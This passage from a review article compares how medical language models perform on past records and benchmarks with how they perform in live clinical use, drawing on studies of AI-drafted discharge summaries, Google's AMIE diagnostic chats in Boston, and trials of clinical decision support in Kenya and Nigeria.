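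Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues published the research in JAMA Network Open in 2026 as *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*. Imperial's page instead names JMIR AI, which published the team's earlier paper on developing the method with 52 stays, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. The 1,294 stays in the 2026 study began between September 2022 and September 2023, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, so this was a test on past records. It supports a claim about the quality of the drafts, but it can't show whether a tired doctor at the end of a shift would catch the errors in them, or whether family doctors would give better follow-up care.

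A Dutch hospital got a less favourable result. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians judged 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which one the model wrote. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. The two studies asked different questions, but the doctors' summaries seem to differ between the hospitals more than the models' do. So whether a model does better than doctors at this task may depend largely on how well the local doctors write summaries.

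Two live deployments offer evidence about workflow. At Stanford, 11 hospital doctors used drafts from a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports low potential for harm, less burnout and modest time savings. A trial with 11 doctors can show that a tool is usable, but it can't rule out rare, serious errors. At the European hospital Yuksel studied, staff sent less feedback after the assistant expanded from a 28-physician pilot to the whole hospital. Hospitals therefore can't rely on users to report a model's mistakes once the model is in routine use.

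### A chatbot before the appointment

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a diagnostic system from Google, at a Boston primary care clinic. AMIE chatted by text with 100 adults who had urgent appointments, asking its own questions to take a history and then suggesting possible diagnoses. A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it, and the researchers sent the transcript to the patient's clinician before the appointment.

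No supervisor stopped a chat, but supervisors added remarks three times, once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and patients needed a computer rather than a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but the participants tended to be younger.

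Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output worked out the final diagnoses from the patients' records. AMIE had listed the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. Its first suggestion was right for 55. Blinded reviewers found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Nobody at the clinic saw AMIE's plans before or during the visits, so this part of the study was a silent run.

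In live use, a model's suggestions can influence the diagnosis it is later scored against, a problem that older records don't have. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and in many of these cases the label was the conclusion of a clinician who may have read AMIE's suggestions first. If a clinician adopted a wrong suggestion and the patient got better anyway, the suggestion would be counted as correct. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these 52 patients than for the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

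The study supports the claim that patients like these can use AMIE safely under close supervision. It had no comparison group, so it can't show that their visits went better because of AMIE.

### A randomised trial in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured what happened to patients. They randomised 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, at 16 Kenyan clinics. About half had AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

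Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI. These raw rates don't account for the groups' uneven spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of the 353 patients were in the AI group. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore neither established a benefit nor ruled one out.

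The difference was clearer when expert reviewers assessed the records of a sample of 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher in the AI group, and the odds for treatment plans were 71% higher. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is based on findings of this kind. But prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not differ significantly between the groups, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

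In the trial, the experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. A test of the model on past records could have estimated the 92% figure, but not how often clinicians would follow the advice.

### Trials or benchmarks?

Some researchers would give up on benchmarks and measure clinical utility directly, an objection that Alaa and colleagues discuss. The results in Science lend it some support, since Brodeur and colleagues conclude that models have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning" and that prospective trials are now urgent. If every leading model scores well on benchmarks, another high score adds little information, while a trial can reveal that clinicians ignore good advice.

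The main objection to relying on trials is that they are too slow. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients from April to July 2025, and Nature Medicine accepted the paper in June 2026. The model behind AI Consult was GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), and OpenAI had released several newer generations by then. A model can even change during a study. Halfway through the 100-patient study in Boston, the researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the chats had become too slow. Studies of past records are also slow to publish. The Science paper on o1, a model from December 2024, appeared in April 2026. But a hospital can rerun a test on its own records within days of a new model's release, which it can't do with a trial.

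Trials also need many patients. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of patients in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per group, or more than twice as many as the Kenyan trial enrolled in total. Randomising clinicians instead of patients usually raises the number further. Two good models probably differ from each other by less than a good model differs from no model, so a trial to choose between them would have to be larger still.

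Trials are too slow to replace benchmarks for choosing among dozens of models, but that doesn't make benchmark scores more trustworthy. If hospitals have to rely on a quick test, it is more important to know whether that test predicts what happens in live use.

### Do results on records predict results in use?

The closest test of this comes from two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers examine patients, draft a care plan and revise it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician then examined each patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and afterwards rated the health worker's two plans without knowing which was revised. For some patients, university doctors rated the same plans from the written notes alone.

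The university doctors preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The revised plans were also no closer to the physicians' own plans. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

One explanation is that the notes left out things the physicians had learned from the patients. Abaluck and colleagues checked this by giving the model the symptoms the physicians had recorded. Its feedback improved, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The university doctors may also have given credit for plans that looked more thorough. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans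 closer to the physicians'.

The evidence on AI Consult supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Before the randomised trial, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported that clinicians who had the tool in a live study at the same chain of clinics made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The trial then found no significant difference in treatment failure. These results could both be right, because about 98% of patients in each trial group had no treatment failure, so even a real drop in errors might prevent only a few failures.

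AMIE also looked better in simulation than in the clinic. It outperformed primary care doctors in earlier studies with actors playing patients, but in Boston it did about as well as the clinicians, and real patients rated its conversations somewhat lower than the actors had. The results are only loosely comparable, because the doctors in the earlier studies could only type to the actors, while those in Boston could examine their patients and read their files and AMIE's transcript.

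Each of these comparisons involves a single tool. They suggest that reviewers who see only the notes can overestimate how much a model improves care, but they provide no evidence about how models rank against each other. No study yet seems to have scored several models on past records and then compared them in live use.
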